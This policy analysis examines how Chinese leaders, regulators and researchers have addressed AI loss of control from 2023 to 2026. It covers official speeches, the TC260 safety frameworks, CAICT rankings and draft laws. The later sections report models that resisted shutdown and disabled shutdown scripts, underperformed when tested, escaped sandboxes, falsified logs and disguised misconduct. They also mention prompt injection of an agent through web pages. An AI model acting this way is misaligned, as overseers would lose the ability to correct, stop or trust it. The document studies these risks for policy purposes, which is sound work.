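The best Chinese reply to Gao came from Xue Lan, who moderated the session. He warned that developers of the most advanced models might be unable to predict when a model would exceed its limits. Gao's rule works only if someone can identify the dangerous systems, and Xue doubts that even their makers can do so in time. Yao's point that AI safety lacks theoretical guarantees supports Xue's doubt. By Gao's standard, the DeepSeek model that put its task ahead of its restrictions might already qualify for limits, depending on how strictly a regulator interpreted "design".

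Xue's objection also applies to the slogan. A more capable model strengthens China only while Chinese operators can direct it, so a state that fears weakness has its own reason to want proof of control. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), a Chinese statement issued after the first Western calls for a pause, had already argued that controlling the risks is meant to keep development steady and healthy rather than to hinder it. Gao could accept that argument. But if Xue is right, regulators would have to test models during training and sometimes make companies wait for the results, which would limit development.

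## What China's leaders have said about loss of control

Gao Wen, Xue Lan and Chen Yixin can each make a case to the Party, but the leadership decides whose fears become policy. Since May 2023, the top leaders and central Party organs have spoken about controlling AI many times, usually in a sentence or two of a longer text. Nearly all of these statements contain some word for control, and in each case the reader has to work out what the speaker meant by it, who he thought was in danger, and whether he acknowledged that a Chinese system could be the cause.

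*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), finds that "loss of control" has no established meaning in Chinese writing on AI. Authors generally treat it as the opposite of control, so any system that falls short of what they count as control is out of control. An official who thinks of control as obedience to the censors could therefore describe a chatbot that endorsed Taiwanese independence as a loss of control without contradicting Chinese usage.

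### The National Security Commission, May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the day Musk arrived in Beijing, Xi chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission, to which he had presented his holistic approach in 2014. The official news agency Xinhua reported that the meeting discussed the need to "safeguard political security and improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence", according to the Associated Press's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023). The Chinese for the second half of that quotation is 提升网络数据人工智能安全治理水平, roughly "raise the level of security governance for networks, data and AI".

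Few official sentences bring AI and Party rule so close together, but this one was part of Xinhua's list of tasks, which also included an early-warning system for national security risks, legal work and public education. The published account contains no claim that AI endangers political security. The commission probably had misuse and content in mind, since it grouped AI with networks and data, where enemies steal secrets and citizens find forbidden material. Seven weeks earlier, the CAC had published draft rules for chatbots offered in China, so Chinese systems worried officials at the time, mainly because of the content they might produce.

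Xinhua also reported that the Party must prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios". The instruction covers national security as a whole, including wars and sanctions. A foreign reader could easily connect it to a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the same day. But officials prepare such meetings well in advance, so neither the statement nor Musk is likely to have influenced what Xinhua reported.

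The Beijing Youth Daily also called on officials that week to ensure "the safety, reliability and ability to control AI", according to the Associated Press. Xi had used almost the same phrase in October 2018, four years before ChatGPT, when he told the Politburo's first study session on AI to make the technology "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The phrase has since become a stock ending for official sentences on AI, so its appearance in a later text is weak evidence of new alarm.

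### A stop button at the United Nations

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries must prevent AI "from turning into a runaway wild horse", as quoted by MIRI. He wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". A stop button is useful only if the machine might otherwise keep running against its operators' wishes, so Zhang was talking about loss of control in the strict sense. He named no country and described a danger that all states should prevent together.

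As an ambassador, Zhang spoke for the government but didn't set its priorities, and he may have been matching the tone of a meeting at which Zeng Yi warned of extinction. Three months later the government put a similar idea into its Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks developers to keep AI under human control at all times (始终处于人类控制之下). The ethical norms that Xue Lan's committee published in 2021 had used nearly the same words. Li Qiang and then Xi took up the idea, so the scholars' wording seems to have risen from an expert committee to the general secretary in five years. One reason may be that it commits nobody to a particular test or limit.

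### Two clauses in the Third Plenum decision

In the Third Plenum decision of July 2024, the Central Committee discussed AI in three chapters. In the chapter on high-quality development, it grouped AI with aerospace, quantum technology and other strategic industries that need better policies. The passages in the other two chapters deal with AI's dangers.

In the chapter on culture, under a heading on governing the internet, the Central Committee told officials to "improve the development and management mechanism of generative artificial intelligence", as China Media Project translates it. The instructions around it concern online content, the joint management of news propaganda and online opinion, and the protection of children on the internet, so this instruction is about controlling content. The Party is worried here about losing its influence over public opinion, and that worry extends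 to Chinese systems because they are the chatbots most Chinese people use.

The clause on an AI safety oversight system (人工智能安全监管制度) is in the chapter on national security, under a heading on public security. It appears alongside disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Most of these dangers can arise without an enemy, as when a mine collapses because its owner ignored the rules or a careless factory produces contaminated medicine.

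The Central Committee had already dealt with chatbots' politics in the chapter on culture, so the oversight clause would add little if it were only about censorship. This is the best textual reason to think that *anquan* here includes safety in the English sense. The clause could also cover misuse, because the text mentions AI immediately after cybersecurity, a term Chinese officials use for attacks by hostile states as well as for technical failures. China Media Project traces the idea of an oversight system to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which also asked developers to keep AI under human control.

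The Party published study materials to explain the decision to officials. They discuss the oversight clause only in terms of ordinary matters such as employment and privacy. But The Economist reported in August 2024 that a study guide, which Xi was said to have edited, also told officials to give up growth that sacrifices safety. The guide reportedly said that AI must always be controllable because it will affect the fate of all humanity, and that regulation should come before harm.

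The guide therefore combines a very large danger with fairly ordinary examples. The drafters may have taken the danger from the language of diplomacy and the examples from problems ministries already had. Or they may have had loss of control in mind but preferred not to describe it to several million officials. The first explanation seems more likely, since officials need examples like these in order to act.

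Security scholars took the clause seriously. In December 2024 the head of an office at the China Institutes for Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, published an essay on AI and national security. AI Safety in China reports that the essay rejected the idea of developing first and governing later, and predicted that AI safety would be a "key area of work for the next five years" because the Third Plenum had included it. The risks it covered ranged from deepfakes and cyberattacks to scientific innovations that set off a catastrophe, and included developing more slowly than other countries. The essay used the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" but did not explicitly discuss AI escaping control. If the Central Committee meant its clause to refer to loss of control, even a specialist at a think tank this close to the security authorities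 apparently did not know.

### Ding Xuexiang's rhino

When Ding Xuexiang spoke at Davos on 21 January 2025, he had real authority over AI as executive vice premier and head of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. He called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino" (灰犀牛), meaning a large and likely danger that people ignore. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, no top Chinese official had applied the term to AI competition before, leaders rarely label risks this way, and government action followed when they did so in finance.

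Ding feared what governments and companies would do in a race, but he didn't say that AI might escape its operators. He hoped that international rules would make AI an "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not a "Pandora's box". He compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver can't confidently accelerate on a motorway. Both main camps in Beijing can use this image. Scientists can take it to mean that laboratories must have working controls before they build stronger systems, while developers can take it to mean that the purpose of safety is to let China develop AI quickly.

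He described the danger as one to every country but said that China would not take part in "reckless international competition", which implied that the danger came from other countries. DeepSeek had released its R1 model the day before, and many Americans soon took it as a sign that China had nearly caught up, so the audience had reason to doubt him.

Reuters had named Ding as one of the officials Musk met in 2023. If Musk's warning about a superintelligence unseating the Party made a lasting impression on anyone, Ding is the most obvious candidate, but his published remarks in Davos don't reflect it. The remarks don't support Musk, but they don't contradict him either, because Ding would hardly have discussed the Party's fall in front of foreign executives.

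### Emergencies and the Politburo, February to April 2025

The next two official statements were addressed to Chinese officials and are more revealing than the Davos speech. On 25 February 2025 the government released a new National Emergency Response Plan, replacing the 2005 version. It lists AI safety with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies among the risks that officials must monitor. Three days later the Politburo held a study session on building a safer China, at which Xi discussed AI together with natural disasters, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. According to AI Safety in China, the session called for preventing such dangers before they occur.

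The leadership was following the Third Plenum here in treating AI as one of the things that can go badly wrong in a large country. This classification helps the argument that uncontrolled AI threatens China itself, because officials who deal with mines, medicines and epidemics expect disasters to have domestic causes and inspect Chinese firms to prevent them. An official who thinks of AI this way needs no persuading that a Chinese laboratory could cause a disaster. But the classification also weakens the argument, because he thinks of a disaster as an event that kills people or damages property, and that the state survives, sends help and often uses the rescue to show how well it works.

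The Politburo returned to AI on 25 April, when Zheng Nanning gave his lecture. The official readout calls for China to build an "independent and controllable" (自主可控) base of AI hardware and software, and later for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". The word "controllable" (*kekong*) concerns foreign suppliers in the first passage and the behaviour of AI systems in the second. Xi did not specify which behaviour worried him.

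Most of the readout is about development, including chips, data, talent and industrial use. The passage on risk calls for laws and ethical guidelines as well as monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi also described AI as an international public good that could benefit humanity, but he did not say who would suffer if the risks materialised. The word "controllable" could cover both Zheng's warning that AI might start to improve itself and a narrower worry about unreliable products. Xi may have chosen the phrase for its breadth, or simply because he had been using it since 2018.

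### Li Qiang at the World AI Conference

Premier Li Qiang was more specific in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. He told the World AI Conference that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI, whose staff were in the hall. The word "humanity" excludes weaker meanings of loss of control, because a human being is still directing a chatbot when a hacker misuses it or a user tricks it into criticising the Party. Li could only have been contrasting human control with control by nobody, or by the machine.

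The organisers published a summary of the speech but not the full text. Concordia AI's staff report that Li covered some of these topics in more depth than the summary does, but they found the main messages very similar to those of his speech at the same conference a year earlier. He also wanted countries to agree on global rules quickly, and he proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Speaking as the host of an international event, he described a danger to everyone.

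Chinese leaders also heard the warning from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the people best known for making it, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. He visited China for the conference, and before it began he met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member, in a group that included Andrew Yao. Hinton later told a vice-minister of science that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI thinks he probably raised loss of control in both meetings, because it dominated his public speeches in Shanghai. The official readouts do not specify which risks they discussed. Chen is quoted on combining scientific innovation with safety governance, but that remark is too general to show whether they discussed loss of control.

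Li had earlier said that people should stay in charge of AI. When he warned of loss of control again in June 2026, he said the risk that they would fail to do so was growing.

### Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026

Xi appeared at the conference for the first time on 17 July 2026 and gave a speech of about twenty minutes. The hosts of ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, an American podcast on Chinese technology and politics, called it his most substantive speech on AI so far.

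Xi said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" because AI was advancing at a staggering speed. This is the clearest reference to loss of control by China's top leader. He called for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

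The list is almost identical to the one in the Politburo readout of April 2025, except that the 2025 list ended with AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable" and the 2026 list ended with human control. "Controllable" doesn't specify who is in control. Xi also mentioned misuse separately from human control, so he wasn't treating them as the same thing. Of the statements by China's top leaders, this one is the hardest to interpret as only about enemies or censorship.

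Xi also spoke of "endogenous and derivative risks". Chinese regulators use "endogenous" (内生) for dangers that come from the technology itself rather than from its misuse, such as reasoning that not even a model's developers can trace. Such dangers can arise without any hostile person, and in a system from any country. Two months later, Chen Yixin published an article that he claimed explained Xi's thinking on AI, but he organised it largely around hostile people, so it covers a narrower range of dangers than Xi's speech.

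Monitoring, early warning and emergency response work once something has started to go wrong, and they depend on officials noticing in time and still being able to act. That might not be possible if a system hides its behaviour, as Zeng fears. Xi did not propose any limit on what laboratories may build.

Xi also did not say whom uncontrolled AI would harm. He spoke about what countries should do together, and his audience was foreign as well as Chinese. ChinaTalk's hosts thought he was speaking to the world. They took his opening reference to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the American meeting that gave AI research its name, as a friendly gesture to the United States, and his passages on inclusiveness as an appeal to poorer countries. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) points out that right after the line on human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national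 security concept" in AI, a request aimed at American chip controls. Yet his own Party had put AI oversight in the national security chapter of its reform programme two years earlier. Xi would probably answer that China's measures govern its own companies while America's hold back other countries. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that Chen Yixin repeated the complaint about overstretching in September.

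Xi's strong commitment to open source (开源) in the speech is hard to reconcile with a fear of losing control. One of the podcast's hosts thought open source was the subject that animated Xi most. No ministry can switch off every copy of an open model, so a leader who expected AI to start acting on its own before long would have reason to hesitate. Xi may think today's Chinese models are too weak for this to matter, or he may not have connected the two subjects. Open models also bring China influence abroad that he can already see, while the harm from an open model that nobody controls is still hypothetical.

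Xi had also agreed with President Biden in 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. That agreement covered one use of AI, while the Shanghai speech was about AI in general. Xi has so far made no comparable public statement about AI escaping control and endangering the Party or China in particular.

### *Qiushi* and the "intelligence explosion"

In mid-November 2026, the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie Endowment scholar who follows Chinese views on AI safety, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

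Readers disagree about how to translate 爆发 (*baofa*), the ordinary word for a volcano erupting or a war breaking out. Business writers also use it for booming sales, so some Chinese readers prefer the looser "intelligence burst". The phrase "intelligence explosion" goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set one off and leave human intelligence far behind. Chinese writers usually translate Good's phrase with a different word, 爆炸 (*baozha*), which is also used for a bomb exploding.

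If *Qiushi* meant Good's idea, it was warning about recursive self-improvement, and the obvious place to intervene would be the laboratories that use AI to do AI research. If it meant only a sudden jump in ability, whatever the cause, the warning would apply to any very capable system and point to no particular remedy. The rest of the claim is the same under either reading. AI is out of control if its goals depart from what people expect and it endangers their survival.

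The official committee TC260 had already raised the idea in September 2024, when it wrote that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. China Media Project described this as the final flourish on a long list of more ordinary risks. In September 2026 the committee wrote that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" that included recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether it might exceed human control. The *Qiushi* warning closely resembles these passages, but *Qiushi* is a higher-ranking publisher.

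Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, as jacquesthibs notes, and it does not call for slowing down. This is compatible with Sheehan's assessment of the language and the outlet, because an authoritative outlet can print strong language without any new instruction to ministries. *Qiushi* also prints a range of opinion. In May 2026 it carried an article by Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, that presented AI as a driver of industrial change and the speed of China's development as a strategic question. Yu isn't hostile to safety, since he had warned about AI and weapons of mass destruction at the 2025 conference, but his emphasis differs from that of the November article.

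But the editors of the Central Committee's journal are not independent, and they would be unlikely to print a warning that AI might end human life if the leadership objected. They also published it at a delicate time, a few days before Xi met Trump at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short account of the meeting adds little detail. The article may have been meant to prepare officials for such an agreement, or to show the Americans that Beijing was serious. Either purpose would give it more weight than a theorist's private opinion, though still much less than an order.

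The *Qiushi* text also weakens the claim that Chinese warnings are mainly for foreigners. Foreign analysts read the journal closely, but its intended readers are Party officials, many of whom must study it. Xi had spoken of loss of control at an international conference, and four months later the journal published a starker version for officials at home.

### How the statements compare

The judgements in the table are interpretations, and the entries for the Politburo are the least certain because the readouts are so general.

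| Statement | Meaning of control | Who is in danger | Chinese systems as a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission, May 2023 | Probably content and misuse | The Party and state | Yes, of forbidden content |
| Third Plenum on generative AI, July 2024 | Content | The Party's hold on opinion | Yes |
| Third Plenum on AI safety oversight, July 2024 | Accidents and perhaps loss of control | The public, and humanity in the study guide | Implied |
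| Ding Xuexiang, January 2025 | Restraint in a race between countries | Every country | Denied |
| Politburo, February 2025 | Accidents | The public | Implied |
| Politburo, April 2025 | Independence from foreign suppliers, and reliable AI | Not stated | Implied |
| Li Qiang, July 2025 | Loss of control | Humanity | Not mentioned |
| Xi Jinping, July 2026 | Loss of control, with misuse as a separate danger | Not stated | Covered by general wording |
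| *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Loss of control | Human survival | Covered by general wording |

China's leaders have become more explicit about loss of control since 2023, but none of their statements describes AI itself as a danger to the Party. Where they suggest a danger to the Party, they attribute it to forbidden content or an enemy. Where they describe AI itself as the cause, they either refer to a danger to humanity or don't specify who is at risk. A leader could easily make the connection, but ministries are unlikely to change what they do because of a danger they have to infer.

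### Wording that would settle the question

To confirm that uncontrolled AI would threaten China itself, an official statement would have to name AI as the cause, the Party's rule as the thing in danger, and China as the place where it could happen. An invented example is 我国人工智能系统失控将危及政治安全, "loss of control over our country's AI systems would endanger political security". Without "our country's", the sentence could be about American models, and without "political security", it would repeat what *Qiushi* has already printed. With "abuse" in place of "loss of control", it would be Chen Yixin's argument.

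Where the sentence appeared would matter nearly as much. It would be the strongest evidence if it appeared in a Politburo readout, a Central Committee decision or a speech by Xi to the National Security Commission, and much weaker evidence if it came from a diplomat in New York.

The Party could also make the connection with a much smaller change. Officials must already keep non-political risks from turning political, and a later text could give AI escaping control as an example of such a risk. That would tie the warning to doctrine officials already know, and no one would have to write that a Chinese laboratory might bring down the Party. An official admission seems most likely to take this form, because Chinese drafters prefer to extend an existing phrase.

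No Chinese law yet defines loss of control in AI. If an AI law defined it as illegal output or the hostile takeover of a system, the leaders' statements about preventing it would cover only censorship and defence. That would count against the argument that uncontrolled AI would threaten China itself. A Politburo statement that Party leadership guarantees human control over Chinese AI would reject the argument more directly, because it would mean that the leaders had heard the warning and concluded that it applied to other countries.

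Xi may speak differently to senior officials in private than to an international conference. *Qiushi* often prints his internal speeches months or years after he gives them, so it could still publish a longer version of his April 2025 remarks to the Politburo than the readout gave.

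## Whether China's rules, tests and laboratories match the words

Leaders give up almost nothing by promising human control of AI, so their promises are weak evidence of what the government believes. A rule that slows a company down, or a test that could embarrass one, is better evidence because officials have to give something up to impose it. Since 2024, Chinese regulators and state researchers have written far more about loss of control than the leaders have said about it, but few of their texts impose any obligations.

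### Three frameworks in three years

The fullest official treatment is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published in a new version every September since 2024. Each version classifies the risks of AI and proposes technical and managerial remedies. The committee wrote the first version to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the English text in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

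On loss of control, the first version of the framework said only that future AI might one day compete with people for control. In September 2025 the committee added an account of how this might begin. According to the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times, AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Inspectors who prepare for a model slightly better than the last one would notice such a leap too late. The committee also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the framework now gave technical advice for each stage of a system's life.

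The CAC published expert commentaries on its website explaining the second version of the framework. One expert wrote that the new principle was meant to guard against a loss of control that threatened human survival and development, and mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, according to China Daily. Official doctrine treats political security as the foundation of national security, so Wang's list puts the Party's survival unusually close to humanity's. But he doesn't appear to have claimed that a runaway system could end Party rule.

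The regulator therefore published talk of human survival on its own website more than a year before *Qiushi* printed its warning. But an expert commentary that accompanied the same framework, quoted by China Media Project, said it would also "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. Both motives may be sincere, but publishing a document that helps companies sell their products requires little sacrifice.

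TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week. The framework no longer treats the danger as only a future one. A boxed passage cites industry reports of models that refused users' orders to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script. It also describes models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done, and some that broke out of isolated test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concluded that such behaviour raises new doubts about whether people can control and interrupt AI, and about whether safety tests work.

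TC260 also described an agent that is given a legitimate task but decides on its own to attack a computer system, and does so. It said that serious cases could cause large cybersecurity incidents without warning. In Chen Yixin's article, published the day before, people always launch the attacks. TC260's scenario is much closer to what Zeng Yi fears.

The technical guidance's principle on loss of control now repeats a sentence from Xi's July speech almost word for word, two months after he delivered it. The drafters also added agents that run out of control as a risk needing special attention, but they did not turn the principle into a limit on what laboratories may train.

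Elsewhere in the document, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation and development "the first priority" (第一要务). A commentary in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, points out that the document's long list of risks includes cognitive warfare, the loss of cultural diversity, the constraints of carbon targets and unlawful content that threatens ideological security. TC260 also counts foreign export controls among the "inherent" safety risks of AI. A company that read the whole document could easily conclude that models resisting human control were one worry among dozens.

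### Guidance that companies may ignore

None of the three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the third version is a yardstick regulators can use to measure companies, not a mandatory law, according to Hangzhou.com.cn's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said companies that follow it will earn more trust from their users. According to Geopolitechs, the CAC did not rush to issue new binding law after its 2023 generative AI rules, and has kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

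Guidance of this kind can become national standards, as TC260's tests for chatbots' political answers did in 2025 after starting as a technical document in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks the frameworks may likewise preview technical standards and possibly regulations. But TC260's list of six drafting priorities for 2026 includes agent safety, guardrails and the protection of personal data, with no mention of loss of control.

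The remedies in the third version are most concrete for agents. Under an appendix, operators should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and have a person approve risky operations. When they retire an agent, they should cancel its credentials and clear leftover processes. OhmyNews compares this to how an employer hires, supervises and dismisses staff. TC260 also proposes five grades of risk, with detailed rules for each industry, and a regulatory sandbox where companies can test new products under supervision and qualify for exemption from some liability.

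These are sensible precautions, and an agent with few permissions can do little damage even if it misbehaves. They work less well against the models described in TC260's boxed passage. A person who approves risky operations has to rely on what the system reports, and a system that hides its actions can report harmless ones instead. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the document, said the accompanying checks combine companies' self-assessment, verification by outsiders and re-inspection by regulators. If models can recognise a test, all three checks could reach the same wrong result.

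The state's technicians admit that some of the testing does not yet exist. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China urgently needs routine professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails, the filters and training that stop a model doing what it shouldn't (China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). On 15 September, one day after the new framework's release, a foreign ministry spokesman answered questions about American warnings by citing the framework, which is voluntary, as proof that China guards against AI "getting out of control" (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)).

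### Rules for agents and for research

Chinese regulation has moved fastest on agents. On 5 February 2026 the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of security risks in some versions of OpenClaw, the "Lobster" agent. In March the national computer emergency response centre warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data, and that it might misinterpret its user's requests. A week later the MSS issued a "safe lobster farming manual". TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, using and removing the program, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing- and Singapore-based research group Concordia AI.

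TC260 then set up an AI safety working group, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. At its first meeting, on 31 March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Its vice-chairs include one from a research institute of the police ministry and others from the emergency response centre and CAICT, so scientists and security officials now draft the standards together.

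The committee also published a 90-page study that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), most of the study concerns data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one agent to another. The study also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, though an engineer would want both for ordinary reliability, even without any fear that AI might escape.

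In May 2026 the government issued a policy on agents, and it plans a mandatory safety standard for them. Most Chinese national standards are voluntary. Mandatory standards carry the prefix GB, recommended ones GB/T and guidance documents GB/Z. The existing standard on agents' identities, GB/Z 185-2026, is only guidance. If the planned standard made companies prove that an agent would stop when told to, it would be the first binding rule aimed at the behaviour TC260 has described. It would be an ordinary cybersecurity rule if it covered only passwords and data leaks.

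The binding rules that reach furthest into laboratories are measures that the industry ministry and nine other bodies finalised on 2 April 2026. The measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which must review AI projects before they proceed. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The drafters first asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but removed that condition from the final version.

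The ethics measures fill part of a gap in the 2023 rules on generative AI, which exempt models not offered to the public. An ethics committee could in principle stop a dangerous training run, but the institution proposing the project appoints the committee or pays an outside centre to review it. CAICT and another state institute have yet to write the standards for these reviews. Unless the standards require reviewers to look for deception or self-copying, reviewers will probably focus on privacy, bias and consent.

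Eight days later the CAC and four other agencies issued their rules on AI companions. The rules banned virtual partners for minors. But the agencies dropped a draft requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user is at serious risk, and replaced it with a vaguer duty to intervene. They also narrowed the rules to services that offer continuous emotional interaction. These changes showed how readily regulators give way when companies find a requirement costly or hard to meet at scale.

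### Emergency plans and a law without a date

China's national emergency plan has included AI safety among the risks to monitor since February 2025. On 22 September 2025, TC260 issued practice guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI incidents. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the guidelines give officials a common vocabulary but do not explicitly deal with frontier risks. They would be much more useful for dealing with a chatbot that leaked medical records than with a system that was copying itself to servers abroad.

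Experts proposed more in a November 2025 report published by a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report, and about 40 specialists contributed. They wanted countries to share early warnings and agree on emergency protocols, which would include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. But according to AI Safety in China, the official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

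A general AI law could give the government explicit power to do these things at home. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans have been vaguer. In 2025 legislators added AI to the Cybersecurity Law instead, without creating new binding duties for AI developers. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation, a stage that can last for years.

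Legal scholars have written three model laws. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, leads one of the groups. He cites scientists' warnings about superintelligence and wants a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. In early 2026 his group said its next draft would require developers to guard against catastrophes caused by technical loss of control. A rival group at the China University of Political Science and Law also called for rules on extreme risks. Scholars at Nanjing University published a shorter draft in April, 13 pages against about 30, that mainly sorts AI by uses such as policing, lending and health care.

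The Party stopped Ant Group's share listing without any such safety valve, and it could probably stop a laboratory in the same way. But a law would also require somebody to watch for the danger and specify in advance what should trigger a halt. Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a comprehensive law is needed. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued against one, on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

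### How a state think tank ranks the danger

The clearest evidence that officials do not treat loss of control as urgent is a November 2025 report on AI safety by CAICT, the industry ministry's research body, which helps write standards and tests models. In it, CAICT ranked self-awareness and loss of control in future AGI as a "medium-low" priority.

CAICT judges each risk by its severity, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control scored very high on severity but low on the other two. Data leaks by customer-service chatbots in certain industries scored low on severity but high on the other two, which made them a medium priority, ahead of loss of control.

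This ordering is defensible, since regulators have limited staff and a leak is happening now. But the method suits problems that people can fix after they occur. If a loss of control can't be reversed, waiting until it becomes likely may leave too little time to prepare, because methods of control take years to develop. CAICT partly concedes this by also recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

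The ranking is one institute's view and predates the incidents that TC260 catalogued ten months later, but it fits the institute's other findings. CAICT observed that foreign safety tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. The political tests came first and still take up most of the effort.

CAICT's own measurements mostly concern misuse. Alongside the report it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". When people without expertise asked the models for attack code, they got working code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models resisted requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes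 only 53.7 per cent of the time, and more advanced attempts to trick them less than 40 per cent of the time.

In February 2026 CAICT released its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. The older benchmark tested the content of a model's answers, its resistance to attack and its safety in applications. The new one adds tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also covers settings such as energy, finance and transport, as well as agents and the platforms that run them.

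This is a real change in what CAICT, a government-backed tester, says it will look for, but it had not yet shown what it finds. In 2025 its published results had narrowed to hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact) and coding security. In the first results of 2026, agents running on phones and other devices rarely produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe tasks. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and Concordia AI thought it unclear when CAICT would test the rest. The institute usually publishes results without naming the models, which spares companies the embarrassment that might make them improve.

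### What the models do

Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors frontier models. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, after a new version of the platform went live, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold (AI Safety in China). The platform also covers foreign models, so these trends do not reflect Chinese models alone.

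The split fits the companies' incentives. A company whose model helps a criminal faces angry customers, bad publicity and possibly the police. Nobody yet punishes a company whose model behaves differently when it detects signs that it is being watched, so engineers have less reason to work on that problem.

Chinese university researchers have studied the problem directly. A team at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten frontier models tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight did so more than 65 per cent of the time. Some falsified logs when they thought they might be shut down, and others broke rules to please the person they served. Models that reasoned better did not behave better, but they tended to break the rules openly and justify it, while other models used deception. The test design raises these rates, because an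 agent doing ordinary work can usually finish a task honestly. The results still show that the models often chose to complete the task when they could not do so without causing harm.

Yang Min's group at Fudan University found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to disguise their misbehaviour as legitimate work. Concordia AI counted more than 700 technical safety papers by Chinese authors between April 2023 and November 2025. So China has researchers who know how to look for these failures, but no regulator requires companies to let them do so.

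Companies have taken some steps of their own. Thirteen signed commitments on agent safety in February 2026. By October, Concordia AI's newsletter had reported a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, limits on offensive hacking by Moonshot's Kimi, and work by DeepSeek to stop agents cheating on their tasks. A staged release requires some sacrifice from a company because it delays general access to the model. The other steps require less, and they mostly deal with hacking and unreliable agents, which customers care about too.

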